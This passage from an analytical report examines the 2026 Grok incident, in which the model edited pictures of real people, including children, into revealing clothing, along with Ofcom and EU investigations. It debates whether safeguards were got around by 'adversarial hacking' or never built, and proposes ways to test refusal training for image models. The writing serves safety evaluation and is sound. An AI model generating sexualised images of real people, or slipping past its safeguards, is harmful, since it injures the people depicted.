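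Cress and McMahon (2026) reported for the BBC, in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, that X first referred reporters to a statement about users' responsibility. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that the changes covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok Assistant on X, and involved blocking by country. On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear.

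Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). On 15 January it welcomed the changes but kept the case open. By October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission has its own investigation, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026.

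#### Failed safeguard or permitted use

Taylor Wessing quotes a statement in Grok's defence that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" and that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes get unexpected results. By that account, Grok had a safeguard and attackers got around it. But Vergnolle describes simple prompts, unlike the elaborate attacks researchers use to defeat refusal training.

Some of the edits may have been within X's rules at the time. A model told to refuse only illegal pictures might allow an edit that puts a real person in a swimsuit, and X restricted such edits only after the outcry. Blocking by country is also a product rule, since it depends on the user's location and not on what the model has learned to refuse. Grok's public posts and the Grok Assistant differed because the new rule was not applied everywhere.

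The pictures of children are different, because a policy against illegal content would already have covered them. Either the safeguards failed or Grok had no effective ones. Vergnolle favours the second explanation, arguing that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU. This is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show whether anyone had trained the image model to refuse.

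The design of that model is also uncertain. xAI, Grok's developer, had earlier described an autoregressive image model, but Ofcom refers only to "a Grok model" and doesn't identify the system that made the edits. The incident therefore can't count as evidence that refusal training fails in models that generate images token by token.

### What the published rates leave out

Developers don't rely on refusal training alone to keep harmful pictures from users. They filter text too, so this doesn't show that they consider refusal training weaker for pictures than for text. For Images 2.0, OpenAI detects and investigates biological misuse with the same procedures it already uses for its text models.

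To measure transfer, a developer would need to switch off every external filter and test the system with pairs of requests that share the same harmful aim, one asking for a text answer and the other for an image. The developer would count harmful outputs, written refusals and harmless substitutes separately, then repeat the test with each filter on alone and with all of them on together. Testing harmless requests in both forms would measure over-refusal.

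The most useful addition to these documents would be test results for a version of the same generator without refusal training. At least one developer has had something close to this, since OpenAI tested Sora 2 using a helpful-only model. If the untrained version produced harmful pictures for 80% of adversarial prompts and the trained version for 20%, refusal training would have prevented three quarters of the harmful pictures. If the untrained version's rate were 22%, the training would have had very little effect. Good filters could reduce the final rate to about 1% in both cases, and a card that published only that rate would make the two systems look the same.
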